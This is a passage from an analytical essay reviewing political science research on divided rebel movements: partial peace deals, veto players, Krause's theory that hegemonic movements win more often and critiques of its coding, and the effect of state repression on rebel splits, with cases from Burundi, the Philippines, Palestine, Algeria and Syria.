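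The main doubt about the veto-player results is whether having more parties causes wars to last longer. State weakness, rough terrain and smuggling may produce both many rebel groups and long wars. Long wars also give new groups more time to form. David Cunningham's monthly data should help with the second problem, but not the first, if they track groups as they enter and leave. There is also some risk of circularity, because it is easiest to tell that a group could have fought on alone when it actually did so.

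### Peace with some of the groups

A government that can't get every rebel group to sign a peace agreement can still sign with those that are willing. According to Kathleen Cunningham's summary of Desirée Nilsson's research, these partial agreements can get some groups to stop fighting but rarely end the whole war. Chad's government signed with one rebel group after another while new ones kept appearing.

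Nilsson's 2008 article *Partial Peace* found no sign that leaving some rebel groups out of a peace deal made the signatories less likely to keep the peace. She argues that a group knows who else is still fighting when it signs, so it has already taken into account the risk that they will continue. Groups that can't accept that risk presumably don't sign, so her result is better evidence about willing signatories than about groups that a mediator has to pressure into a deal.

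Which groups sign first seems to matter a good deal. Nineteen parties signed the Arusha agreement of 2000, which was meant to end Burundi's civil war, but the facilitator had barred the two main rebel organisations, the CNDD-FDD and Palipehutu-FNL. The agreement did not reduce the violence. Nelson Mandela, who had taken over as facilitator, and later Jacob Zuma then dealt with the armed groups one at a time, beginning with the strongest. The CNDD-FDD signed a power-sharing deal in 2003, and its leader, Pierre Nkurunziza, later became president.

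Palipehutu-FNL held out until 2009 and got little for it. By then it had few military prospects, and the government had little need for its signature. In the earlier example, B could demand more for signing last only because it could still do 25 worth of damage to the government by fighting on. If A's departure had left B able to do only 5 worth of damage, waiting would have been a mistake.

Jesse Driscoll (2012) argues in *Commitment Problems or Bidding Wars* that fragmentation can help to build peace. He models the end of a civil war as a contest to form a coalition. A civilian ruler promises rebel commanders a share of future wealth if they join the state, then plays them off against one another. Driscoll supports the argument with data on warlords in Tajikistan, which had a civil war from 1992 to 1997.

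The logic depends on commanders being replaceable. Suppose a ruler has a revenue of 100 and needs any three of five commanders to hold the capital. The three he has chosen demand 30 each, but the two left out would each accept 10. The ruler can threaten to replace whoever asks for the most, so the three lower their demands. If the five had a single leader, no commander would be left outside to undercut him.

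This need not contradict the veto-player argument, because the two concern different kinds of groups. A commander with two hundred men usually cannot keep a war going alone, so he is not a veto player, however many others like him there are. The hardest case may be a movement with a few strong groups, each too big to ignore but unable to speak for the others. That would fit the dissertation's finding that moderately divided movements did worst, although no study described here tests the explanation directly.

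The kind of peace Driscoll describes also does little for the cause that the commanders were supposedly fighting for. They get a ministry or a customs post for themselves, which they may not keep. Yaqub Salimov, a Tajik militia leader, became interior minister and later went to prison.

### The Philippines after 1996

The Moro National Liberation Front (MNLF), led by Nur Misuari, began fighting for a Muslim homeland in the southern Philippines in the early 1970s. Hashim Salamat broke with Misuari later that decade and founded what became the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF). The MILF emphasised Islam more than the MNLF did and was strongest on mainland Mindanao, while Misuari's stronghold was the Sulu islands.

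In September 1996 the government signed a final peace agreement with the MNLF alone. Misuari became governor of an autonomous region that had existed since 1990, and the government agreed to take several thousand of his followers into the army and police. The deal looked good for the state, which had settled with the older organisation by giving it the leadership of an existing institution.

The MILF kept its weapons and its camps. It agreed to a ceasefire in 1997, but in 2000 President Joseph Estrada declared all-out war and the army overran its main base, Camp Abubakar. The MILF survived, and talks resumed. In March 2014 it signed a comprehensive agreement, and in 2019 voters approved a new autonomous region, the Bangsamoro, with wider powers and a guaranteed share of national revenue. The MILF's chairman became its first interim chief minister.

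The MILF, which held out, therefore got the better deal, as the example of A and B would predict. But this took eighteen more years, during which it lost its headquarters and could have lost everything. The government in Manila also changed between 1996 and 2014, so the better terms may owe as much to that change and to outside mediation as to the MILF's patience.

Most of the MNLF did not return to full-scale fighting after the 1996 deal, which fits Nilsson's result. Misuari's followers did attack the army in November 2001, but his impending loss of the governorship seems a likelier cause than the MILF's war. In September 2013, as the government neared an agreement with the MILF, fighters loyal to Misuari attacked Zamboanga City. A state that makes a second deal over the same territory may have to take something away from the people who signed the first.

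Divisions within the Philippine state also disrupted negotiations. In 2008 the government and the MILF were ready to sign an agreement on ancestral land, but the Supreme Court blocked it. To the rebels, this was little different from the government breaking its word, and some MILF commanders responded by attacking towns. One of them, Ameril Umbra Kato, later left to form his own armed group, which rejected the eventual peace agreement.

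### Do talks themselves split rebel groups?

Kato's departure is one of many splits around peace negotiations, some of which states encourage deliberately. India has often handled insurgencies in its north-east by negotiating with one organisation at a time, which gives each a reason to cut its ties to the others. In Burundi, the Tanzanian and South African facilitators were willing to talk to breakaway factions, so a commander could get his own place in the negotiations by forming one. Smaller factions of both main rebel organisations signed ceasefires years before the main factions did.

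Other splits are unplanned. Members who disagree about the final aim can postpone the argument during a war, but not once they have a draft agreement to accept or reject. In 1976 a Mizo rebel leader in India publicly committed himself to peace, then had to back out because his own soldiers refused. Concessions can also give leaders something new to fight over, such as seats on a regional council set up under a settlement.

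Mediators can make this worse by looking for moderates. Kathleen Cunningham points out that who counts as a moderate depends on the mediator's point of view, and that sorting factions into moderates and extremists draws attention to differences the factions might otherwise have tolerated. During the Darfur talks, one rebel organisation broke away from another, and the governments of Sudan and Chad exploited the split.

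Groups that reject a deal may attack those that sign it. In *Negotiation in the Shadow of an Extremist Threat*, Best (2012) studied news reports of events between Palestinian groups from 1989 to 2009 and found that the share of events that were violent tended to rise after negotiations between the Palestinian leadership and Israel. In Iraq, Sunni and Shiite militias both attacked the Sons of Iraq, former insurgents who had made a deal to fight alongside the Americans. Laying down arms altogether may be no safer, since *Either with us or against us* documents violence against demobilised rebels.

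Rebel groups sometimes stay united during talks, though. Guatemala's rebel groups formed a joint organisation in the 1980s to coordinate their war and their negotiations, and it signed the agreement that ended the war in 1996. Uniting can give rebels more bargaining power and make them look more legitimate.

It is also hard to tell how many of these splits the talks caused. Governments and mediators may open negotiations because a movement is already under strain, and leadership quarrels often come before a split. Timing may explain why talks seem to divide movements while concessions seem to reduce the number of organisations. Every faction wants a place in the negotiations, but once the state has delivered concessions, some factions have less reason to exist.

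### Does a ruler gain by keeping opponents divided?

If a divided movement settles for less and is easier to play off against itself, a government might want to keep it divided. Rebecca Best offers a version of this argument. In her model, a government makes an offer to one of two factions, and the value of the deal to the excluded faction depends on how much the two have in common. A deal worth 40 to the faction that signs might be worth 32 to an excluded faction with similar aims, because it also likes the new schools and laws the deal would bring. The same deal might be worth only 8 to an excluded faction with very different aims. If fighting on is worth 20, an excluded faction with similar aims accepts the peace, while one with very different aims tries to wreck it.

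She argues that governments negotiate despite the risk of more violence because mistrust between factions can be useful to them. A faction that fears its rival may accept less from the state, and two factions fighting each other are a smaller threat. Her evidence comes from four periods of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, which can only illustrate the argument, but it supports the view that governments may choose negotiating partners more for their strength than for their moderation. Besides peace on better terms, she counts a greatly weakened opposition as a gain for the government, even if the war continues.

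Long wars hurt governments too, so if the veto-player estimates are even roughly right, a government that multiplies its opponents may suffer the consequences for decades. Dividing a movement should work best when the resulting groups are too small to fight alone. Splitting a strong organisation into two fairly strong ones probably makes the government's position worse.

The political scientist Brenton Kenkel has also questioned whether rulers benefit from division, using a model of a ruler who extracts wealth from a population made up of rival groups. People can put their effort into producing things, resisting the ruler or competing with one another. Division weakens their resistance, but rivalry also takes effort away from production.

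Whether a ruler gains from a divided population depends on where his income comes from. Suppose a united population puts 70 of its 100 units of effort into production and 30 into resistance, and the ruler takes 40 per cent of the output, or 28 units. A divided population puts 50 units into rivalry, 40 into production and only 10 into resistance. The ruler can now take 60 per cent, but he gets only 24 units because output has fallen. If his income came instead from a mine worth 100 units that needed little local labour, division would raise his take from 40 to 60, and he would have a reason to prolong it.

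Kenkel's result concerns rulers who want revenue, and it is deduced from assumptions about how people divide their effort, not measured. A government fighting for survival may accept a ruined province if the alternative is losing it. But the model accounts for what the state wants from the population, which the studies of concessions leave out. Rulers have a stake in people getting along if they need those people's harvests and taxes, but not if they only want the oil under their land.

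## Do divided movements lose their wars more often?

A movement can win concessions for decades without achieving the independence or change of government it is fighting for. Peter Krause argues that movements with one dominant group are more likely to achieve these goals, and that an alliance of several strong groups is a poor substitute. His cases fit the argument closely, but they are few, and his results depend a good deal on how he codes them. Data on individual rebel groups provide little evidence that groups with rivals are defeated more often.

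### Why one dominant group might do better than an alliance

Krause assumes that every group in the dual contest, even the eventual winners, puts its own survival and strength first. Most of the offices, money and status that come with independence go to whichever group leads the movement when it wins. The leading group therefore wants to win soon, while a strong rival may do better if the war goes on until it has taken the lead.

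Suppose leading the movement when it wins is worth 90 and following is worth 10. If the groups turn down a deal now, the movement still has an even chance of winning later. A challenger with a 30 per cent chance of taking the lead by then can expect 17 from waiting, which is more than the 10 it would get today, so it has a reason to wreck the deal. A small group with a 2 per cent chance of taking the lead can expect only about 6 from waiting, so it does better to accept. With these numbers, any group with more than about a one-in-eight chance of taking the lead gains by wrecking the deal.

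An alliance does not solve this problem, because the leading group cannot credibly promise to share the offices once it controls a state. Krause therefore expects a united movement, in which all the significant groups belong to one alliance, to behave much like a fragmented one.

Krause also expects challengers to use violence in ways that hurt the movement. They may attack the state to win supporters from their rivals, which political scientists call outbidding, or try to drag the whole movement into a war it is not ready for, which he calls chain-ganging. Supporters usually know which group carried out an attack and reward it with recruits and money, while the state often retaliates against the leading group, which it knows better and fears more. A dominant group can ignore such attacks because no rival is close enough to replace it. It can also tell the state clearly what it wants, and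 the state has more reason to believe that the group can stop the fighting.

The best evidence for this part of the theory is that groups changed their behaviour when their rank within the movement changed. In 1965 Fatah was the weakest of four significant Palestinian groups, with a few hundred members. It began raiding Israel, partly to stand out from its rivals and partly to pull the Arab states into a war. The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), then a separate and stronger body, and the Arab Nationalists Movement (ANM) both tried to stop the raids. But recruits and donations were going to Fatah, and in October 1966 the ANM began its own raids. The raids and Israel's reprisals helped cause the war of June 1967, in which Israel took the West Bank and Gaza.

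By 1969 Fatah was the strongest group and controlled the PLO. The Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP), which had grown out of the ANM, was losing ground. It hijacked airliners and challenged the king of Jordan, where the groups had their bases, while Fatah negotiated ceasefires and pressed the PFLP to return the planes. In September 1970 the Jordanian army attacked the Palestinian groups, and by the end of 1971 it had driven them all out of Jordan. Neither group had changed its leaders or ideology, so those factors cannot explain why the two swapped roles.

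### Seventeen campaigns

In his 2014 article, Krause divided the history of the Palestinian movement since 1965 into ten campaigns and that of the Algerian movement from 1944 to 1962 into seven. He scored a campaign as a total success if it produced a state, a moderate success if it won control of territory or new governing institutions, and a limited success if it won recognition from the United Nations. He counted the rest as failures.

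| Structure of the movement | Failure | Limited success | Moderate success | Total success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmented (12 campaigns) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| United (3 campaigns) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hegemonic (2 campaigns) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The total success is Algeria's independence in 1962. When the National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt in 1954, it was the weakest of the significant Algerian groups, and it used much of its strength against other Algerians. In the first two years it killed 6,352 Muslim civilians and 1,035 Europeans. By 1958 it had absorbed or crushed every serious rival. President Charles de Gaulle wanted to negotiate with a more moderate Algerian partner but could not find one, partly because the FLN had ordered its units to kill anyone who might play that role.

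In 1962 the OAS, a secret organisation of European settlers, tried to sabotage the peace by attacking Muslim civilians and French soldiers. The FLN refrained from retaliating for months. One of its leaders had feared that anyone who dealt with the French during such attacks might look like a traitor to his own side. In Krause's view, the FLN could take that risk because no other Algerian group was strong enough to benefit from the damage to its reputation.

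The moderate success is the Palestinian campaign of 1986–1996. The civil war in Lebanon had worn down Fatah's rivals, and Fatah controlled most of the money that Arab states gave to the movement. When an uprising broke out in the occupied territories in December 1987, Fatah soon gained considerable control over it and kept it largely nonlethal. The Oslo accords with Israel followed in 1993. They created a Palestinian Authority with limited powers in Gaza and parts of the West Bank, but left borders, settlements and the status of Jerusalem unresolved.

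Each movement got its best result in its only hegemonic campaign. If each movement's best result had been equally likely to come in any of its campaigns, the chance of this happening in both would be 1 in 70. But that figure is valid only if whoever defined the campaigns and classified the movement's structure in each did so without knowing the outcomes.

### Where does a campaign begin and end?

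Krause knew how the campaigns turned out, and Schulhofer-Wohl (2015), in *Article Review 30*, objects that Krause's article gives no clear rule for deciding when a campaign begins and ends. If a researcher codes a new campaign whenever a movement's structure or fortunes change, structure and success are more likely to correlate. Schulhofer-Wohl would prefer to measure both over fixed periods.

The answer can depend on how campaigns are dated. Krause treats 1974 as a separate campaign, the shortest of the Palestinian ones, in which the movement was united and won limited success, including observer status at the United Nations. The movement was fragmented in the years before and after. If the campaign included those years, the same diplomatic gain would count as a success for a fragmented movement.

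The hegemonic Palestinian campaign also had more time to produce something that counts as a success. It lasted about ten years, while the other nine campaigns averaged a little over four.

Schulhofer-Wohl also questions Krause's scale for measuring success. The scale treats recognition and new institutions as steps towards a state, but Krause does not show that movements which take these steps are more likely to get one. If they aren't, only one of the 17 campaigns, Algeria's last, bears on statehood.

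Some of the failures are debatable even on Krause's scale. Israel withdrew its settlers and troops from Gaza in 2005, during a campaign that he codes as fragmented. In 2012, during another fragmented campaign, the UN General Assembly raised Palestine's status to non-member observer state. Krause could reply that Israel left Gaza for its own reasons and kept control of most of Gaza's borders. He could also reply that the UN vote changed little on the ground, but he counted observer status as a limited success in 1974.

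The most important dispute is over Hamas, the Islamist group founded at the start of the uprising. Schulhofer-Wohl points out that standard histories describe it as a powerful rival to Fatah by the early 1990s, especially after the Gulf states cut off the PLO for siding with Iraq in 1990. He adds that Israel signed the Oslo accords partly because it feared that Hamas's rise might soon leave it no one to negotiate with. If so, the Palestinian movement won its greatest success partly because Fatah's dominance was in danger.

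Krause replied to reviews of his book *Rebel Power* (2017) in *Roundtable 10-16* (McAllister, Bakke and colleagues, 2018). The Israeli military put foreign funding for Hamas in the West Bank and Gaza at about $1 million a year in 1992, while Fatah was still taking in more than $100 million. In polls from 1995 to 2000, Hamas always had less than a third of Fatah's support. The two were closer in killings of accused collaborators in Gaza, where Fatah killed 211 between 1987 and 1993 and Hamas killed 75, just over a third as many. Krause expects that including the West Bank would widen the gap, but he admits he is less sure of this coding than of most others.

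He had also changed his mind about the late 1990s. The article codes 1996–2000 as fragmented and a failure, while the book codes 1995–2000 as hegemonic and a moderate success. The theory fits both versions because he changed the coding of both the structure and the outcome. The earlier starting date may partly explain the better outcome, since the campaign now includes Israel's September 1995 agreement to hand several West Bank cities to the Palestinian Authority. Fixed periods would avoid this kind of problem.

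The book's coding of 1994 also fits the theory poorly. Hamas briefly came within a third of Fatah's support that year, so the movement was not hegemonic, yet Krause codes the year as a moderate success. A count by year might therefore show a weaker relationship than a count by campaign.

### Four movements and their enemies

*Rebel Power* adds the Irish and Zionist movements, for a total of 44 campaigns over 140 years. According to Krause's summary of the results in McAllister and colleagues, hegemonic movements won a state in 40 per cent of their campaigns. United and fragmented movements never won one, although together they ran many more campaigns than hegemonic movements did. One of the three united campaigns had some success.

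This is a large difference, but there is less evidence for it than the number of campaigns suggests. A movement that wins its state normally stops fighting for one, so four movements can supply only a handful of total successes, however many campaigns their histories are divided into. The campaigns within a movement are also connected. Two of the reviewers, Wendy Pearlman and William Quandt, object to scoring each one separately when a setback can prepare for a later victory. The Zionist movement is scored as failing between 1920 and 1939, but in those years it built the institutions and armed forces that it used to win in 1948. Krause himself raises the possibility that movements do best if they are fragmented first, while weak groups drop out, and hegemonic later.

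The book's figures on behaviour support the theory's claim about leading groups better than its claim about challengers. Leading groups tried to restrain violence in 91 per cent of cases and escalated it in 24 per cent, with some doing both in the same campaign. Challengers escalated violence in 52 per cent of cases and restrained it in 45 per cent. Leaders were therefore much more cautious than challengers, but challengers were not much more likely to escalate than to hold back.

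All four reviewers praise the book, but several think that Krause pays too little attention to the enemy. He replies that comparing a movement with itself at different times holds its opponent roughly constant. Israel has always been strong and committed to the territory, yet the Palestinians have done better in some periods than in others. This is a good answer for Israel's basic strength, but it works less well for France, whose attitude to its colonies changed greatly during the Algerian campaigns. By the time the FLN dominated the movement, France had given up Indochina, Morocco and Tunisia, and Quandt notes that French opinion was deeply divided over Algeria.

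Morocco is a counterexample to the idea that a movement needs a dominant group to win. According to another reviewer, Adria Lawrence, France broke up Morocco's leading nationalist organisation in 1952 and exiled the sultan the following year. The movement split, and rural and urban violence followed. France then brought the sultan back and granted independence while the movement was at its most fragmented, largely to concentrate on keeping Algeria. Lawrence thinks France might have left Algeria even if the FLN had still been fighting its rivals. The French army believed it was close to crushing the FLN when de Gaulle decided to end the war.

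She also doubts that the earlier Algerian groups all had the same goal. Ferhat Abbas, who led one of them, had long campaigned for French citizenship, and in 1944 he wanted an Algerian republic federated with France. If a movement was not yet seeking independence, we can infer little about its structure from its failure to win it. Krause replies that by then Abbas had rejected assimilation and was demanding an autonomous Algerian republic. He cites Quandt's 1967 interview with Abbas, who said he had expected independence after a long period of negotiation. On this evidence, most of the movement probably wanted some form of self-rule after 1944, but not all of it wanted a complete break.

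Eritrea is a useful further case because Krause analysed it after developing the theory, and because it was not a European colony at the time. The Eritrean People's Liberation Front drove out its main rival, the Eritrean Liberation Front, and later won independence from Ethiopia, which had one of the best-equipped armies in Africa. But it won while allied with the Tigray People's Liberation Front, an Ethiopian group that led the overthrow of the government in Addis Ababa. Krause counts the two as belonging to different movements, since the Tigrayans had no claim to govern Eritrea. This distinction is sensible and suggests that allies cause fewer problems when they do not want the same office.

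In 2014 Krause predicted that unity deals among the Syrian rebels would matter much less than changes in the balance of power between them. Civil War Paths describes how rebel groups in the north-west gradually lost their independence within a joint military council in Idlib and came under the leadership of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the group that led the offensive against Assad in late 2024. This fits his prediction fairly well. But rebels elsewhere in Syria kept their own commands, so the movement was probably not hegemonic by his definition. Assad's foreign backers were also busy with other wars by late 2024.

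### Failing to win and being defeated

Krause's category of failure includes campaigns that did not end in defeat, so a theory of why movements fail to win does not necessarily explain why they lose. The expulsion of the Palestinian groups from Jordan and the Algerian campaign of 1946 to 1951 both count as failures, and neither movement made progress towards a state. The Palestinian groups suffered a military disaster, while the two main Algerian parties contested elections and avoided violence altogether.

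Most studies of civil war classify wars by how the fighting ended, usually as a victory, a settlement or a stalemate. *Rethinking rebel victory in civil war* (Wedgwood Young and Florea 2025) argues that each label hides important differences. For example, the Afghan rebels won when the Communist government fell in 1992, but they were soon fighting each other for Kabul.

The largest recent dataset on this question comes from Ogutcu-Fu and Akcinaroglu, whose January 2026 report has not been peer-reviewed. The dataset covers 266 rebel groups between 1980 and 2023 and records how each group's own war ended.

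| Ending | Groups | Share of the 132 endings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the government | 54 | 41% |
| Attrition | 43 | 33% |
| Government victory | 23 | 17% |
| Rebel victory | 12 | 9% |

Attrition means that a group became inactive without winning, losing or signing anything. About one in ten of all these endings were rebel victories, and fewer than one in five were government victories. Divided movements could therefore win less often without the state defeating them more often. They may instead sign an agreement for less than they wanted or become inactive.

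The data record none of these endings for the other 134 groups, some of which were presumably still fighting. Twelve rebel victories are too few for any statistical method to show much about which groups win.

### Allies, rivals and how a group's war ends

An earlier study by Akcinaroglu, *Rebel Interdependencies and Civil War Outcomes* (2012), covered civil wars from 1946 to 2008 and linked cooperation among rebel groups to better outcomes for them. A later attempt to reproduce the result failed, but it lacked a key variable from the original analysis, so the result is neither confirmed nor refuted. If allies help only under certain conditions, an analysis without data on those conditions may find no effect because it combines cases where allies help with cases where they don't.

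The 2026 report distinguishes between rebel groups that have allies, rivals, both or neither, and uses the groups with neither as the baseline.

Groups with rivals but no allies reached agreements with the government at about twice the baseline rate (hazard ratio 1.99) and were defeated at about a seventh of the baseline rate (hazard ratio 0.14). The result for defeat is only weakly significant, and with just 23 government victories spread over four kinds of group, a few more defeats could change it a lot. It is still hard to reconcile with the idea that rivalry leads rebels to military defeat.

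Like the defectors Staniland studied, a group with a dangerous rival and no allies may have only the government to turn to. The government may also prefer to buy off a group that is already fighting the government's other enemies. Either would help explain why such groups rarely last until the army defeats them.

More agreements with individual groups do not necessarily shorten a war. Suppose a single rebel group settles at a rate of 5 per cent a year, so that its war lasts 20 years on average. Four rival groups might each settle at twice that rate, 10 per cent a year, but their war would still last about 21 years on average because it would end only when the last group signed. This is one way to reconcile the report with David Cunningham's finding that wars with more veto players last longer.

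Allies seem to help groups survive. Groups with allies but no rivals ended by attrition at about half the baseline rate (hazard ratio 0.51). An ally can lend weapons or shelter when a group runs short, which may get it through a bad year.

Ogutcu-Fu and Akcinaroglu write that groups with both allies and rivals ended by attrition 2.6 times as often as groups with neither, but this misreads their own numbers. The 2.622 figure is an interaction term, which measures how far the combined effect of allies and rivals differs from what their separate effects would produce. To compare these groups with groups that have neither, one has to multiply that figure by the separate ratios for allies and rivals.

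0.509 (allies) × 0.879 (rivals) × 2.622 (interaction) ≈ 1.17

| Hazard ratio for attrition | No rivals | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| No allies | 1 (baseline) | 0.88 |
| Allies | 0.51 | 1.17 |

Groups with both allies and rivals therefore ended by attrition about 1.2 times as often as unconnected groups, not 2.6 times. They ended by attrition about 2.3 times as often as groups with allies but no rivals (0.879 × 2.622).

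The corrected figures suggest that having both allies and rivals is about as risky as isolation, rather than far more dangerous, as the report's reading would imply. They also suggest that rivals cancel the benefit of having allies. Perhaps allies draw a group into their own feuds, or have less help to spare when they are fighting other rebels. The three ratios alone are not enough to tell whether 1.17 differs from 1 by more than chance, because that also depends on how the errors in the estimates are related.

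These results concern groups, while Krause's theory is about movements. If a group signs an agreement and disbands, its war is over, but the people it claimed to represent may be no closer to a state. The report also does not sort movements by whether one group dominates, so it cannot test his main claim. Its results are more relevant to the common belief that rebels who quarrel lose, and they give that belief little support.

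In his dissertation on conflicts between 1989 and 2017, Longoni makes a related distinction between rebel sides made up of loosely connected groups and those made up of competing groups. Neither is a unitary movement, but loosely connected groups are not necessarily rivals.

Splits during a war may affect both how it ends and whether peace lasts. Findley and Rudloff (2012), in *Combatant Fragmentation and the Dynamics of Civil Wars*, simulated wars in which the parties could splinter. Splintering changed how long the wars lasted and how they ended, but it did not always prolong them. In a 2016 article on recurrence, they found that wars in which a party had splintered were more likely to start again. A plausible reason is the commitment problem, since a leader who could not hold his own side together during the war will find it hard to guarantee a peace. A study that stops when an agreement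 is signed would count some of the wars that later restarted as successes.

### Do divided movements fail, or do failing movements divide?

Division and failure could occur together even if division did no harm. A losing movement may split over whom to blame, and a winning state can buy off one faction and arrest another. Lawrence makes this objection to Krause in McAllister and colleagues, arguing that fragmentation can be a consequence of failure because states cause it through co-optation and repression.

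Krause responds that in both movements he originally studied, one group became dominant before the movement's greatest success, and did so when prospects looked poor. Fatah became dominant after its expulsion from Lebanon, while its leaders were in exile in Tunis. The FLN eliminated its last serious rival while the French were winning militarily and their leaders still insisted that Algeria was part of France. So supporters did not simply rally to a group that was about to win. Krause adds that dominance, unity and fragmentation each followed both successes and failures.

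According to a review of his book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, none of the states he studied managed to create enough division to doom a movement. France armed the FLN's rivals to promote an alternative to it, with little effect, while Britain had some success through covert action and by letting groups fight each other. This is some evidence against the idea that states cause both the division and the failure, although it comes from the same four movements.

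However, French policy helped produce the FLN's dominance. When the revolt began, France dissolved the largest nationalist party and jailed its leaders, although that party had opposed the uprising. The FLN leader Ahmed Ben Bella later said this was exactly what his group had hoped for. A state affects a movement's structure when it affects which group survives, even if it doesn't intend to.

Even if dominance comes before victory, both may have a common cause. An organisation that is good at recruiting, raising money and keeping its members loyal will probably outlast its rivals and fight the state better. Suppose that half of all leading groups are capable in this sense, and that dominance itself has no effect on winning. Capable groups become dominant 60 per cent of the time and win 40 per cent of the time, while the others become dominant 10 per cent of the time and win 5 per cent of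 the time. Dominant groups would still win 35 per cent of the time and other leading groups only about 16 per cent, because most of the dominant groups are capable ones.

Krause's comparisons of the same group at different times help with this, since Fatah in 1970 and Fatah in 1988 had the same founders and much the same aims. But Fatah had also gained money, experience and diplomatic contacts in those years. Some of the apparent effect of having no rivals may come from being a stronger organisation.

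The data on individual groups have a similar problem, which could bias the results in the opposite direction. Other rebels may have little reason to fight a group that is already collapsing. If rivalries form mainly among stronger groups, the army will defeat groups with rivals less often, even if rivalry itself has no effect. This could partly explain the low rate of government victory in the 2026 report.

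Few strong groups will give up their independence willingly, so Krause expects that a group will usually have to fight to dominate its movement. The FLN massacred a rival unit of about 500 fighters in 1955. It later massacred civilians at Melouza whom it suspected of supporting the same rival, which damaged its reputation at home and abroad. Krause scores those years as failures of a fragmented movement and the years after 1958 as the success of a hegemonic one. A movement that tried to copy the FLN would have to go through the fragmented period first, and might not survive it.

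## Does a common enemy unite a divided movement?

The FLN became dominant by killing its Algerian rivals while the French army was hunting it. Many people expect a dangerous enemy to make quarrelling groups settle their differences and unite without one group destroying the rest. Others expect repression to divide a movement further, because it widens the gap between radicals, who want to hit back, and moderates, who want to limit the damage.

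McLauchlin and Pearlman (2012), in *Out-Group Conflict, In-Group Unity?*, argue that repression amplifies existing trends in the procedures and relationships through which a movement's members make decisions. Groups that were already cooperating cooperate more during a crackdown, while existing quarrels get worse. They therefore reject the general rules that repression unites movements or divides them.

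A movement united by a common enemy may split once that enemy is gone. Bakke and colleagues mention the Isaaq, a family of clans in Somalia that presented a united front under the Somali National Movement in the last years of Siad Barre's regime. After the state collapsed, Isaaq clans fought a civil war among themselves.

A bigger threat does not necessarily make rebel groups more united, even while the enemy remains. Suppose two groups each want to survive the war and stay independent. Each thinks that if they join forces, there is a 30 per cent chance its partner will absorb it.

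| Threat from the enemy | Chance of surviving alone | Chance that the alliance survives | Chance of surviving in the alliance and staying independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80% | 90% | 63% |
| Severe | 10% | 50% | 35% |
| Overwhelming | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.9% |

In this example the groups unite only against the severe threat. Each can manage the mild one alone, and an alliance helps too little against the overwhelming one to justify the risk of betrayal. How much difference unity would make therefore matters more than how dangerous the enemy is. When the groups notice this also matters. Afghanistan's older factions combined against the Taliban only after losing Kabul.

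*Divided We Fall*, a dissertation on Palestinian leaders in Israel and Kurdish leaders in Turkey, describes a similar pattern but explains it differently. Under moderate pressure, leaders set aside their differences over ideology and strategy. When the political system is unusually open, they are freer to compete over ideology. When it is almost closed, they have to rethink their whole strategy, and they disagree about the new one. The dissertation studies leaders of excluded minorities, so some of its findings may not apply to rebel commanders, but armed groups also split over how to respond to extreme pressure.

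### What mass killing does to a rebel group

Schubiger (2023), in *One for All?*, expects a rebel group to become more likely to split when the state kills large numbers of civilians because it thinks they support the group. She also expects the group's fighters to become more determined to fight the state and closer to their immediate comrades.

The killings bring in volunteers who want revenge or protection, and who are often committed to fighting the state but not necessarily to the aims of the group they join. A group that has lost its civilian helpers and has to keep moving also has less time to screen and train recruits, just when it has more of them. During El Salvador's civil war, the rebels responded to bombing by splitting battalions into small units, some with no more than five fighters. Fighters in such units learn to trust one another but hear less from their leaders.

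The commanders may disagree about how to respond. A commander who wants to break away then has loyal subordinates, a complaint against the leadership and plenty of angry young people to recruit. Schubiger's argument depends on loyalty within small units. If fighters trusted neither the leadership nor each other, they would desert one by one, and the group would shrink or disband instead of splitting.

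The Irish Republican Army split in 1969–70 over how to respond to violence and discrimination against Catholics in Northern Ireland. About half its members joined the new Provisional IRA, which also attracted most of the new recruits. But a group can gain many recruits without splitting. The Provisionals later cut their membership and reorganised, and the Tamil Tigers became more selective after the anti-Tamil violence of July 1983 brought them many applicants.

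Schubiger tested the argument on 382 armed groups that fought their governments between 1946 and 2008. Using a list of campaigns in which a state had deliberately killed at least 1,000 noncombatants, she identified the groups whose supposed supporters were among the targets. These were about half of the groups, and 22 per cent of them later split, compared with 5 per cent of the others. When she made the two sets of groups more comparable and controlled for other differences, the gap was 23 percentage points.

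Her way of counting may exaggerate this gap. For the targeted groups, she counts splits from the year the killings began. The untargeted groups have no such date, so she starts counting after the first five years of the conflict. An untargeted group that collapsed in its third year was therefore very unlikely to be recorded as splitting. She gets a similar result with a two-year cut-off. Without any cut-off, the effect is still positive, but it is not statistically significant in the models that reweight the untargeted groups to resemble the targeted ones.

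She also followed the groups year by year until their first split, which avoids the problem. Without controls, her estimate corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 1.6, with a margin of error from 0.9 to 2.6. With controls, the ratio is about 4, but the margin runs from 1 to 16 because many groups lack data and drop out. A third method, which matched groups with similar histories, gave no significant results, though the estimates for some years suggested that the killings might reduce splitting. Schubiger says she cannot claim to have identified a causal effect.

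Other causes may also have contributed to these splits. Of the 43 targeted groups that split, 18 did so more than five years after the killings began. By then, their leaders, sponsors or fortunes could have changed.

Earlier division predicted splits more strongly than state violence did. In the models that include it, a group that had already split was about 60 percentage points more likely to split again. This is consistent with McLauchlin and Pearlman's argument about existing trends, but Schubiger's coding inflates the figure somewhat because it counts a split in the year the killings began as both an earlier and a later one.

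Her results are fairly good evidence that mass violence does not reliably hold rebel groups together, but weaker evidence that it breaks them apart. They also provide little evidence about alliances between groups, so a movement could end up with more organisations that cooperate more closely.

### When the enemy treats groups differently

A state can keep its opponents from facing the same threat. *Ethnicity and Strategic Repression of Protest during the 2011 Syrian Uprising* (2025) argues that governments try to break up a coalition by directing repression at the part they find most threatening. In north-east Syria in 2011, protesters in mainly Kurdish towns were significantly less likely to face lethal repression than protesters in nearby Sunni Arab towns, even where both groups protested at the same rate.

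Kurdish leaders in the calmer towns had less to gain from joining the revolt and more to lose. In the war that followed, the main Kurdish forces kept their own command and mostly stayed out of the fight against Assad. The difference in repression may have contributed to that, but Kurdish parties already had their own aims and history with Arab nationalists, so they might have stayed separate anyway.

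### The Warsaw Ghetto

The Jews of Warsaw faced an enemy that meant to kill them all, but their parties did not combine until most of the community was gone. Bakke and colleagues mention the case briefly. Before the war, Polish Jews had voted for militarist, conservative, centrist and left-wing parties, and under German occupation these parties became the basis for separate resistance organisations. All of them cared about what happened to Polish Jews but disagreed about what to do.

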